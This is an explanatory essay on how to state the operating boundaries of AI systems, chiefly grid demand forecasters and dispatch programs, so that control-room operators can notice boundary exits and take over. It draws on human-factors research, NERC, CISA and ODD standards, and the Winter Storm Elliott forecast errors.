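# Stating the operating boundaries of AI systems so that human operators stay in the loop

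## What an operating boundary is and why an operator needs to know it

An operating boundary is the set of stated limits on inputs, conditions, tasks and permitted actions within which someone has shown that an AI system works acceptably. Engineers in road vehicles and aviation call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain. An AI system usually keeps producing output outside its boundary, and that output usually looks the same as before, so whoever is responsible for the result needs another way to find out that it may no longer be reliable.

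The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, wrote in November 2024 that when an AI system comes with clearly stated boundaries, its function becomes more predictable and operators are better placed to take over. NERC applied this both to systems a utility buys and to those it builds in-house. In grid control rooms, operators keep generation matched to demand from minute to minute, and their AI tools are mostly narrow ones that forecast demand or recommend a response. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presents machine-learning decision support as a way for operators to make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. But critical moments tend to be unusual, and a model trained mostly on ordinary days has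 the least relevant data for them, so operators need to stay able to do the job without the tool.

Suppose a utility's demand peaks at 10,000 MW, so a one per cent forecasting error at peak is 100 MW. Its control room uses a program that predicts demand for each coming hour from the weather forecast, the calendar and recent demand. The program learned from five years of hourly records, during which the temperature ranged from -10 to 38 °C. If tomorrow's forecast is for 41 °C, the program will still return a prediction, but its records include no hour that hot and so provide no direct evidence of whether the prediction is accurate.

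### Four things people call a boundary

The temperature range is a limit on inputs, which is what most people mean by a boundary. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give another example in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025): a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. According to the report, such limits are always approximate because a machine-learned component has data in place of a specification, and nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so the specification stays incomplete. The range "-10 to 38 °C" is therefore a rough summary of the forecaster's five years of data, which might include thousands of hours near 15 °C, a handful above 36 °C, and no very hot hours on a public holiday.

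A user can also apply a system to a task it is not meant for, even when its inputs are ordinary. Suppose an engineer scales down the utility-wide forecast to judge whether one substation will overload. The engineer's conclusion may be wrong even if the forecast is accurate, because demand at one substation does not rise and fall in step with demand across the utility.

Limits on permitted actions define a system's authority. The utility might let the forecaster post a figure on the operator's screen but forbid it to start a generator. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, call such rules policies. People use them to limit what an automated system may do, based on how competent they judge it to be in a given context, and can change them while the system runs. Policies make the system more predictable,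 but only "with respect to the actions controlled by policy". Knowing that the forecaster cannot start a generator doesn't help an operator decide whether to believe its forecast.

The operating boundary also includes the accuracy that the supplier promises within the other limits. Without that promise, "works acceptably" is undefined. Suppliers usually promise an average error, which can hide large errors in a few hours. Twenty hours a year with an error of 1,500 MW each would together add less than 4 MW to the forecaster's average error over the year, but those could be the hours that matter most.

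People write down all four, whereas the error boundary, which separates the cases a model gets right from those it gets wrong, exists whether or not anyone has described it.

### What an operator needs in mind to take over

The operator needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes its definition from Mica Endsley, who in 1988 distinguished three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. On the hot afternoon, perception is seeing that it is 41 °C and that demand is 300 MW above forecast. Comprehension is realising that the temperature is outside the range the forecaster was trained on, so the gap is probably not noise. Projection is expecting the gap to persist or grow towards the evening peak and reduce the reserve.

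The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in a variety of fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance, though this count does not measure how strong the relation is. The committee also says that people overseeing an AI system need to be aware of the system itself, including how well it is performing, how well it is about to perform, and what information it has. For example, operators in a control room can understand the state of the grid very well but know little about the state of their forecasting system.

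Attention and working memory limit how much of this anyone can manage, according to Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. A mental model, which is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and when it fails, eases the limit. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) says people use such a model to direct their attention and to combine what they perceive into an understanding of what comes next. In Endsley's list of awareness errors, which *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* reproduces, errors of perception mostly concern data that are missing, hard to make out, unwatched or misread. A missing or incomplete mental model is the first error listed for both comprehension and projection. An operator who thinks the forecaster is as good at 41 °C as at 25 °C has a wrong model, and a clearer display of the load will not by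 itself correct it.

A stated boundary gives operators part of a mental model of the system that someone else has already worked out. Without it, users have to build their own mental model from experience, and Endsley reports that with machine learning they often get it wrong. Wrong mental models are also hard to correct, and even a correct one may become outdated if the system keeps learning. Klein and colleagues observe that members of skilled teams become predictable to one another by working together for a long time, while bureaucracies with high turnover rely on explicit procedures instead. A sheet of operating limits similarly substitutes for years of experience with the system, which no operator has yet had.

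By the time an operator needs that sheet, they may be less able to use it. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that leaves a person slow or unable to take over from automation. Endsley attributes the loss of awareness to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and a loss of mental engagement. Experiments have also produced this loss. Endsley concluded from some thirty years of such research that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. The paper calls this the automation conundrum.

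The accident record gives this some support. One review that Endsley cites found 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly. Endsley also lists the August 2003 North American blackout as a major accident to which out-of-the-loop failures contributed. These cases involve conventional automation. The argument for applying them to AI is that people still have to step in when the system falls short, and that machine learning is less transparent. Some of Endsley's 2023 remarks on what AI cannot do are now out of date, but the conundrum does not depend on them, and better AI would if anything make it worse.

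People are also poor judges of whether this has happened to them. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed the car's Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. It would be unwise to rely on operators to notice that they, or their tools, have gone outside their limits.

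### Predictable is not the same as accurate

NERC's claim is about predictability, which for an operator means being able to foresee whether the system will handle the next case. This is different from foreseeing the output itself, since an operator who could do that would not need a forecaster. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that aims to found a research field on the subject, makes the same distinction. It argues that people should be able to anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, and that they can often do so without anticipating everything the system does.

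The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars. All six have the same overall performance, 62.5%, but their failures are distributed differently across two features of a trip, how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. Car A's performance depends almost entirely on the bends, car B's almost entirely on the fog, and that of cars C and D on both. The failures of cars E and F follow a more complicated pattern, if any. A passenger who knows how bends affect car A can let it drive on straight roads and take the wheel on mountain passes. A passenger in car F knows only the 62.5% figure, which is little help in deciding whether to let the car drive on a particular trip.

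This thought experiment works because anyone can check for fog and bends before setting out. A real model may fail because of some feature that nobody displays or has thought to measure. Still, the thought experiment shows why two systems with identical test scores can differ greatly in how safely a person can use them.

Writing "-10 to 38 °C" in the manual does not make the forecaster any more accurate on a 41 °C afternoon. Any improvement has to come from what the operator does with the knowledge, such as holding more reserve or going back to an older forecasting method for the day. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends putting predictability ahead of performance. That seems too strong as a general rule for a utility, which pays for forecast error every hour of the year. NERC's claim requires only the paper's weaker premise that the more predictable of two otherwise equal systems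 is preferable.

### From a written limit to a timely takeover

Predictability is only one of four requirements that Klein and colleagues list for joint activity among people. Participants must agree to work together (the "Basic Compact"), be predictable to one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. Under the Compact, anyone about to drop out has to signal it. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may put on the emergency blinkers so that other drivers know not to expect normal behaviour. The forecaster at 41 °C has in effect dropped out without signalling it. Klein and colleagues doubted in 2004 that any automation then in prospect could enter fully into such a compact, and they warned that explicit procedures alone were unlikely to be enough.

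NERC's claim therefore depends on a chain of four links:

- someone has stated the boundary correctly;
- someone, or some device, notices when conditions cross it;
- the operator understands what the crossing means;
- the operator can act in time.

The claim fails if any of the four links fails. The operator may still avoid trouble that afternoon by noticing that demand is diverging from the forecast, but then the stated boundary contributed nothing. Even if each link held nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones had held, all four would hold only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

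An operating boundary is hard to state correctly because a system can face a new situation while every listed condition is still met. The 2025 National Academies report calls settings where this happens open worlds. Suppose a large data centre connects to the hypothetical utility in the sixth year. Demand is now higher at every temperature, so even a mild day at 20 °C, well inside the written range, is unlike any day in the records.

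Noticing a boundary exit, the moment when conditions move outside the boundary, depends on measurements that can be wrong. The same report gives the example of a fog detector in a car, which will make mistakes about fog if it relies on machine vision. The forecaster's temperature input is itself a forecast, so a day forecast at 37 °C that reaches 40 °C would pass an advance check against the limit. People can't be relied on to catch these failures either. Slides of July 2021 on the National Academies website describe how, at higher degrees of automation, people look less at the underlying process and fail to notice when the automation goes wrong. Automation can make this worse by compensating for a problem without showing it. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft whose automation corrects for ice on a wing and gives the crew no sign of it until it is close to the limit of what it can correct,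 so the pilots take over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but in Klein and colleagues' experience such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

Even an operator who gets a message that the temperature is out of range does not know whether the forecast is likely to be too low or too high, or by how much, and the decision depends on both. The 2021 slides attribute a distinct set of failures to this level, in which people do not understand what the automation is doing and so intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. Endsley therefore asks for displays that show how well the system can perform its task in current and upcoming situations, since an operator in the middle of an event has no time to work through a long explanation.

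Whether an operator can act in time depends partly on skill, partly on whether the operator approves each action or supervises a system that acts by itself, and partly on physical constraints. If the invented utility's spare steam unit takes six hours to start and demand peaks at 17:00, a warning at 10:00 leaves enough time to start the unit, but one at 14:00 is too late, however well the operator understands it. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), states that people cannot effectively overcome AI's limits when they are out of the loop. It recommends a safe fallback that can take over the task when the AI system is outside its boundary, which might be a person, simpler automation or a safe stop. A control room cannot stop forecasting, so the invented utility's fallback would have to be an older statistical method or an experienced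 operator's own estimate, and it would have to be ready before the hot afternoon arrives.

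## Choosing the human's role: approving each action or supervising

A person is in the loop if an AI system cannot act until they approve the action. They are on the loop if the system goes ahead when they do nothing, but they supervise it and can stop or override it. Someone who has no way to intervene while the system runs is out of the loop. An "Approve" button does not show which of these roles a person has, because one system may wait for the button indefinitely, while another counts down for a minute and then proceeds.

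The loop here is the one in control engineering, where a controller measures a process, decides, acts and measures again. Military writers apply the terms to weapons. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Boardman and McNeish describe a person on the loop as one who monitors a system and can intervene in real time. They also call this supervisory control. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons draws its main line in much the same place as the do-nothing test. As Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy*, the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it.

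Schraagen's example is Phalanx and Goalkeeper, two naval defence systems from the 1970s that use no AI. Operators set minimum and maximum values for features such as a target's speed and angle of approach, then switch the system on. It searches for, tracks and fires at whatever matches, while people watch and can disable it. This is an operating boundary with a person on the loop, but the system will also destroy a friendly target that matches the criteria unless someone stops it in time.

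NERC's November 2024 paper gives three modes of operation for AI in grid control: active control, co-pilot and decision support. Taken at face value, these names describe how much of the work the system does, but they don't fully specify what happens if the operator does nothing. A system in active control operates equipment itself, so the operator is on the loop at most. In decision support, such as the real-time recommendations that ERCOT describes, nothing happens until the operator acts. "Co-pilot" could mean either, so buyers should ask which kind they are getting. A co-pilot that drafts a switching order and waits for approval puts the operator in the loop, while one that carries out the order after a pause puts the operator on the loop.

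### What each role needs to know about the boundary

Suppose the utility with the demand forecaster adds a second program that reads the forecast and calculates when to discharge batteries and start small gas turbines. The forecaster's limits also apply to this dispatch program, because a bad forecast leads to bad orders.

An operator who approves each order needs to know whether each recommendation falls within the system's operating boundaries. For example, a recommendation to start turbine 3 at 16:00 could come with a note that the forecast temperature is 37 °C and the records contain only a handful of hours above 36 °C. The operator also needs to know what will happen if they decline, and how often recommendations of this kind are wrong.

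*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries, covers AI in the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. It calls it vital for operators to understand the states in which an AI system can fail, including how its false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. For example, suppose there is a real power shortage in 10 of every 1,000 hours. A power dispatch program correctly recommends an emergency start in 9 of those 10 hours, but also wrongly recommends one in 5% of the other 990, or about 50 hours. The program is right in about 95% of all hours, but only 9 of its 59 emergency recommendations are right, or about 15%. An approver who has seen only the 95% figure will trust those recommendations far too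 much.

A supervisor does not look at each order, so they would not read a note attached to each one. They need an alert when the system leaves its operating boundaries, early enough to be useful, and a statement of what the system will do next if nobody intervenes. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest notifying people when a system reaches the edge of its operational design domain, or building in a safety margin around the conditions it is likely to meet. They add that the edge could be difficult to detect.

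CISA and its partners similarly distinguish passive from active systems. Where an AI system only recommends, they suggest feeding its recommendations into the plant's existing change-management process. They urge caution with systems that directly influence control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI rewrites the control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to require a person to step in. A person can therefore be on the loop most of the time and move into the loop when one of these conditions requires it.

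### Whether the person has the time

Suppose the dispatch program announces each turbine start 60 seconds ahead and proceeds unless the operator vetoes it. The operator typically takes 20 seconds to notice the announcement among the other messages, 90 seconds to understand it and decide, and 10 seconds to enter the veto. The veto therefore arrives 120 seconds after the announcement, a minute after the start, so the operator is out of the loop in practice even though the manual describes them as on the loop. The veto window also has to be long enough for slower cases, such as when another system needs attention at the same moment.

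The utility could lengthen the window, or shorten the 90 seconds by showing the operator more useful information. It could also make the program wait for approval, but if the grid needs the turbine within 60 seconds, the operator will still be too late, and the utility will have a missed start instead of an unwanted one. The default should therefore depend on which mistake is worse. An unnecessary turbine start wastes some fuel, while a missed one during a shortage might force the utility to cut off customers, so there is a case for letting the program proceed. When the program is re-energising a line on which a repair crew may be working, an unwanted action is worse than a missed one, so there is a case for requiring approval.

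Boardman and McNeish list several reasons why live supervision may be infeasible: the system may have to respond too fast, communications may fail, there may be more systems than people can watch, or the information may be too complex for a person to process. People can then exercise control only beforehand, by limiting where, when and how the system may act. Engineers already do this with simple devices. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of fuel-injector pumps, which run too quickly for anyone to oversee, so their designers define strict limits and enforce them automatically.

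Manheim and Homewood add, however, that limits suffice without human oversight only if someone formalises every relevant system and scenario. Designers can do this for a pump, but hardly for a machine-learned forecaster on a grid where a data centre can appear in the sixth year. So as systems act faster, their safety depends more on the stated boundary, and people can do less about whatever it leaves out.

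Workload needs a separate check, because an operator can have enough time for each decision but not for all of them. If the dispatch program makes 40 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and each takes 3 minutes to check, approval takes 2 hours, which is a substantial share of the shift but probably manageable. At 400 recommendations, approval would take 20 hours, longer than the shift itself. If the operator can spare only 2 hours, that leaves 18 seconds for each recommendation.

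Even the total for 40 can mislead. If 20 of them arrive in the hour before the evening peak, checking them takes that whole hour, when the operator is busiest with other work. The calculation should cover the busiest hour as well as the shift. An AI agent that takes hundreds of small steps to complete one task raises the same difficulty.

Supervising takes effort, even though the operator makes fewer decisions than when approving each action. Kaber and Endsley (1997) point out in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that a person monitoring automation does less direct control but often has too many components to watch.

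### What experiments found about awareness

An experiment that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995 gives some reason to doubt that approving each action keeps an operator's mind on the job. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people took in the program's answers instead of working out their own. The size of the loss depended heavily on how much control a person kept.

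Kaber and Endsley class a person who merely accepts or rejects a computer's actions as out of the loop, alongside people who supervise or monitor. In military usage the same person would be in the loop, because the term refers to authority over the actions. The human-factors sense refers instead to involvement, and someone can have complete authority over every action while having little idea of what is going on.

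To find out which kinds of involvement matter, Kaber and Endsley divided control into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each function to the human, the computer or both, which produced a scale of ten levels from manual control to full automation. Thirty university students tried to eliminate coloured boxes that were moving towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials the automation cut out three times, for a minute each time. In the other two the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked questions to measure the student's awareness.

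The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the choices themselves and the computer helped carry them out, and with fewer when human and computer generated the options jointly. Endsley and Kaber (1999) also tested thirty subjects in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, and found that automating implementation helped most while everything worked but harmed recovery when the automation failed.

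Letting the human make the final decision seems better than automating every decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), pilots worked with a computer that located and identified targets. They responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they made the final decision to release a weapon than when the system was fully automated. The researchers recommend leaving that decision to pilots on grounds of performance alone.

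Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise and defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is their name for the idea that more automation improves results when it works but worsens them when it fails, as taller trees fall harder. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

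On average, more automation went with better routine performance (+0.51), lower self-reported workload (−0.24), worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29). But of the eleven experiments that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. Endsley and Kiris's experiment found one of the clearest losses (−0.84).

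The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this shift, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This matters for the choice of role because an operator who approves recommended actions is already relying on automation to choose them. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because, going by the results for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown.

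Students were also the subjects in 14 of the 18 experiments, so the results may not hold for professional crews. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with automation, and they showed neither the workload effect nor the drop in performance under failure.

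Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for several reasons:

- What failed was a valve in the plant, while the support system went on working.
- The awareness measure asked which plant parameters were important, and did not ask for their current values.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real difference.
- There was no measure of routine performance to compare with performance under failure.
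- The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did get worse with more automation.

The point about the valve matters most for anyone specifying an operating boundary, because a boundary exit is a failure of the AI system itself and can happen when all the equipment is working. The simulator study is good evidence that working automation need not dull a trained crew, and that it may even help them deal with a plant fault. It provides little evidence about how a crew performs once its automation has begun to give bad advice. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether the effect holds in complex workplaces.

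Jamieson and Skraaning raise a broader doubt in a response to Kaber. They think simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks are a poor basis for predicting performance in a control room. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, reports another experiment in a complex control setting, with results consistent with this view. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. Balfe and colleagues also thought a middle level could bring much of the benefit, potentially at lower cost. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation in driving as mixed.

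None of this quantifies how much awareness a utility's own operators will lose. The utility would do better to put them in a simulator with the real AI system, feed that system conditions from outside its operating boundary while the simulated grid stays healthy, and measure how long the operators take to notice.

### How approval becomes a habit

An operator who must approve each action can also stop checking. Suppose one recommendation in 200 is wrong, and the operator reviews 40 a shift at 3 minutes each. On average, the operator meets one error every five shifts, after 10 hours of checking. Pressing "OK" without checking would have given the same result for the other 199 recommendations. NERC warns that approval can turn into a habit in control rooms. A more accurate system strengthens the habit, because with one error in 2,000, the operator spends 100 hours checking for each error.

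The habit is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems it doesn't flag. It does more harm when errors cluster than when they are spread evenly, and they are likely to cluster outside the operating boundary. After months of good recommendations on ordinary days, an operator may approve a series of bad ones on the first afternoon at 41 °C.

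Recommendations that are hard to understand make things worse. Larwood and colleagues work through an example at an imaginary airport, where an AI system recommends changes to the landing sequence. The example is based on an incident in December 2023, when a controller under heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. If a recommendation takes too long to understand, the system has brought no benefit, and over time controllers may start to ignore it even when it is right, or accept its recommendations without understanding them. One of the two possible causes Larwood and colleagues identify is data at the edge of the conditions the system can handle, so its recommendations may become hardest to understand just when the controller most needs to examine them.

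They suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. A high acceptance rate alone is poor evidence that operators aren't checking, since they should accept nearly everything from a very good system. Approval time is a better measure. If a proper check takes 3 minutes and the typical approval takes 4 seconds, operators aren't properly checking most of what they approve.

A person in this position is in the loop in name only. Manheim and Homewood describe such arrangements as a "veneer of human oversight" on an automated process. Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal human control" when people are there mainly to satisfy a policy and have little or no influence. Such a person may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for something they had no practical means of preventing.

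Manheim and Homewood still accept that a well-designed system can use approval for effective control, but they want a substantive argument that the particular system does. The calculation above suggests that this argument could rest on when the system asks for approval. Approval is worth asking for when the person has a fair chance of knowing something the system doesn't, which is more likely near the edge of the operating boundary than in the middle.

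### What the word "loop" leaves out

Some researchers object to describing human control in terms of a loop because it hides who controls what, and when. Boardman and McNeish grant that the image is clear but think it oversimplifies the relationships involved. They prefer six dimensions of control, each a matter of degree: whether the person can choose freely among the possible actions, can change what the system does, has time to do so, understands the situation, understands the system, and can predict its behaviour. A stated boundary helps mainly with understanding and predicting the system, and doesn't give the operator more time.

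Manheim and Homewood object that the usual scales of autonomy are based on a single loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with a person either inside or outside it. These scales focus on who decides and who acts, but many known failures, such as lost awareness and misplaced trust, arise in orienting, which means making sense of what one observes. Manheim and Homewood also show that the labels depend on where one draws the edge of the system. For example, if a production line runs automatically and a person at the end rejects faulty goods, one can describe the same factory as an automated line plus separate human oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop.

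It is just as easy to overlook when people exercise control. On a hot afternoon, the dispatch program may be carrying out the decisions of an engineer who set the limit at 38 °C two years earlier and a manager who chose a 60-second veto last spring. Though absent, both have more control over the outcome than the operator on shift.

The usual reply is that the human's role can vary within a system. Kaber and Endsley's four functions can be split so that the program monitors and generates options while the operator selects, and the do-nothing test applies to each task separately. Roles can also change with conditions. Methnani and colleagues propose such "variable autonomy", and Manheim and Homewood think it could be a useful way to make human control meaningful, provided the person can understand the case and exercise judgement quickly enough.

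Setting roles task by task answers much of the objection because it makes clear who controls what. But it leaves out the people who set the limits beforehand, unless someone also records their decisions, and operators have to keep track of their current role. The loop terms remain useful as shorthand for what happens when a person does nothing. A specification should state that default in full for each task, along with the time allowed and the name of whoever can change the default.

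### A different role on each side of the boundary

For the dispatch program, the utility could combine supervision inside the boundary, approval near its edge and manual work beyond it. The temperature forecast might be 3 °C out, so the edge zone starts 3 °C inside each limit of the forecaster's records:

| Forecast temperature | Operator's role | If the operator does nothing | What the operator sees |
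|---|---|---|---|
| -7 to 35 °C | Supervises | The program's orders go ahead | An alert if conditions approach a limit |
| -10 to -7 °C, or 35 to 38 °C | Approves | The program issues no new orders | Each proposal, with the nearest limit and the number of similar hours in the records |
| Below -10 °C or above 38 °C | Dispatches by hand, using an older forecasting method | Nothing new starts | A notice that the program no longer controls equipment |

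The December 2025 guidance recommends both kinds of switch that this design relies on. Safety thresholds can bring a person into the loop, and separate thresholds can return the plant to a system without AI.

The design still has to pass the checks on time and workload, and it could fail the workload check in its current form. Suppose the program issues 400 small orders in a shift. This is no problem while the operator supervises, but on a day forecast at 36 °C the operator would have to approve all 400, which would take 20 hours. The operator would start pressing "OK" without looking, on a day when the orders need careful review. It would be better for the operator to approve the program's plan for the coming hour. Approving twelve plans at 10 minutes each would take 2 hours, and a plan gives the operator enough to judge, unlike a single battery order. The program would then have to keep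 to the approved plan and ask again before departing from it.

Another weakness is that the operator's role could change several times in a morning if the forecast wavers between 34.8 and 35.2 °C. Engineers deal with this flicker through hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. For example, the operator might start approving each action when the forecast reaches 35 °C and stop only when it drops below 33 °C.

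Connecting the new data centre would also take the program outside its boundary, but the table would still let it act by itself on a mild day. The utility therefore also needs a trigger based on results, such as requiring approval for each action whenever demand has differed from the forecast by more than 300 MW for two hours in a row.

Finally, the arrangement gives operators their hardest work when they are least practised. Someone who supervises from October to June will have little recent experience of judging a plan, let alone dispatching by hand, when the first heatwave arrives. CISA and its partners say one benefit of keeping people in the loop is that it maintains their training, which is critical in an emergency. To get that benefit, the utility would have to schedule some ordinary days on which operators approve plans or dispatch by hand, even though the program could manage without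 them.

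## Setting the boundary and writing it down

The dispatch program's outer limits, -10 and 38 °C, are simply the extremes of the forecaster's records, and a single hour at 38 °C is poor evidence that the forecaster works at 38 °C. A utility that wants limits it can defend has to take five steps:

1. List the conditions that affect how well the system performs.
2. Choose those that an operator can observe in time to act.
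3. Set limits on them from test results.
4. State how accurate the system is inside the limits.
5. Name the fallback outside them.

### The load forecasts in Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott, which covered most of the eastern United States on 23 and 24 December 2022, exposed forecasting models to conditions unlike those they had learned from. In their joint *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, examined forecasts by eight balancing authorities, which keep supply equal to demand in their areas. Each authority forecast peak demand for both days at four, three, two and one days ahead, and only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, whereas many of these authorities normally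 aim for about 3% or less. Power Magazine reported that one authority's forecast for 23 December was 11.6% too low even one day ahead.

PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, had been forecasting demand well. Its error exceeded 3% on only one day from 1 to 23 December, and its figures suggest that day was the 23rd. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes how staff adjust by hand the combined forecast of a set of models trained on three years of data. On 22 December they raised the forecast for the next day's peak from 124,600 to 127,000 MW. The actual peak was 136,010 MW, so their adjustment closed only about a fifth of the gap.

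While preparing the forecast for 24 December, staff saw that demand on the 23rd was running below their prediction. They wrongly concluded that the holiday was holding demand down and would continue to do so. Slides by the economist Paul Sotkiewicz include a PJM forecast, made at 05:45 on the 23rd for 08:00 the next morning, that was 8.6% too low.

FERC and NERC found several likely causes of the error. Most of the authorities' models used three years of history, which for some included no demand data at such low temperatures. Few past holiday weekends were available for comparison, and few or none were unusually cold. The temperature also fell very fast. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, it dropped from 9 to -14 °C by 23 December. When the temperature falls that fast, heating that normally switches on and off runs continuously. Homes with heat pumps also turn to electric resistance heating, and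 their hourly demand at -23 °C can be up to four times that at 0 °C. Some authorities reran their models with corrected temperatures and their demand forecasts were still wrong, so bad weather forecasts explain only part of the error.

Longer records might not have helped much. PJM (2023) compared demand over the holiday weekend with the previous ten years and called it an extreme outlier in both size and timing. But in January 2024, when PJM's demand peaked at 134,777 MW, nearly as high as in Elliott, the forecast error was within the usual 3%, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024). The comparison is imperfect because by then PJM had Elliott to learn from, but it suggests that high demand alone wasn't the problem and that a limit on total demand would have been the wrong one to write down.

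Unexpected generator failures, more than forecast error, forced authorities in the Southeast to cut off customers. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation had failed. PJM started 23 December with about 31,000 MW more capacity than its forecast peak, so it could have absorbed a 9,000 MW forecasting error if its generators had run.

### Listing conditions and choosing the observable ones

A condition belongs on the list if it changes the forecast error, not just demand. Demand varies greatly between 04:00 and 18:00, for example, but a forecaster can handle that well. To find these conditions, the utility's engineers could train a copy of the program on four of the five years, test it on the fifth, and sort the test hours by error. Any condition shared by the hours with the largest errors is a candidate. Experienced operators will have others to add, particularly conditions too rare to appear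 in one test year.

The second step removes conditions that nobody in the control room can observe before the decision. Elliott's main warning signs remain, because anyone could have read the cold, the speed of the temperature drop and the holiday from a weather forecast and a calendar. The National Weather Service had forecast severe cold for that weekend as early as 14 December.

It is harder to set a boundary on the share of homes with resistance heating, which affects the error on cold days but which an operator cannot see. The utility could use low temperature as a stand-in, since that is when the heating switches on, and retest the forecaster as more homes install resistance heating. A new data centre doesn't appear on a weather map either, but the department that connects large customers knows the connection date, so the boundary statement has to specify who tells the control room.

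The next day's temperature is known only from another forecast, so its limits need the same 3 °C margin as the dispatch program's edge zone. A limit of -5 °C on the actual temperature becomes -2 °C on the forecast temperature.

### How road vehicles and aviation specify the same thing

The term operational design domain (ODD) began in the car industry. J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, defines levels of driving automation, and its 2021 edition gives restrictions on environment, geography and time of day as examples of ODD conditions. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sets out a hierarchy of static and dynamic conditions and a format engineers can use to define an ODD with them. It applies mainly to level 3 and level 4 systems, which drive themselves under limited conditions. A level 5 system could by definition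 drive anywhere, so its ODD is unlimited.

The current edition of ISO's standard dates from August 2023. According to prostep's *Fact Sheet*, one aim of the standard is to let buyers and regulators cite a minimum set of ODD attributes when they procure a system. However, the standard doesn't cover basic test procedures for the attributes or requirements for monitoring them. A manufacturer could therefore follow the format exactly and still have no evidence that it has set its limits correctly.

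ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real-world conditions the system may meet. According to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), designers should bring the ODD as close to the target domain as they can, and must ensure that the system runs only inside the ODD. The forecaster's target domain is every hour of every year, including the afternoon at 41 °C. The fallback handles any conditions in the target domain that are outside the ODD.

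The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the ODD from J3016 but applies it only to the "AI/ML constituent", the part of a system that contains the model. EASA's concept paper on machine learning uses a separate term, "operational domain", for the whole system. For the forecaster, the operational domain might be "day-ahead operation of this utility's grid", and the ODD would be a range for each number that enters the model.

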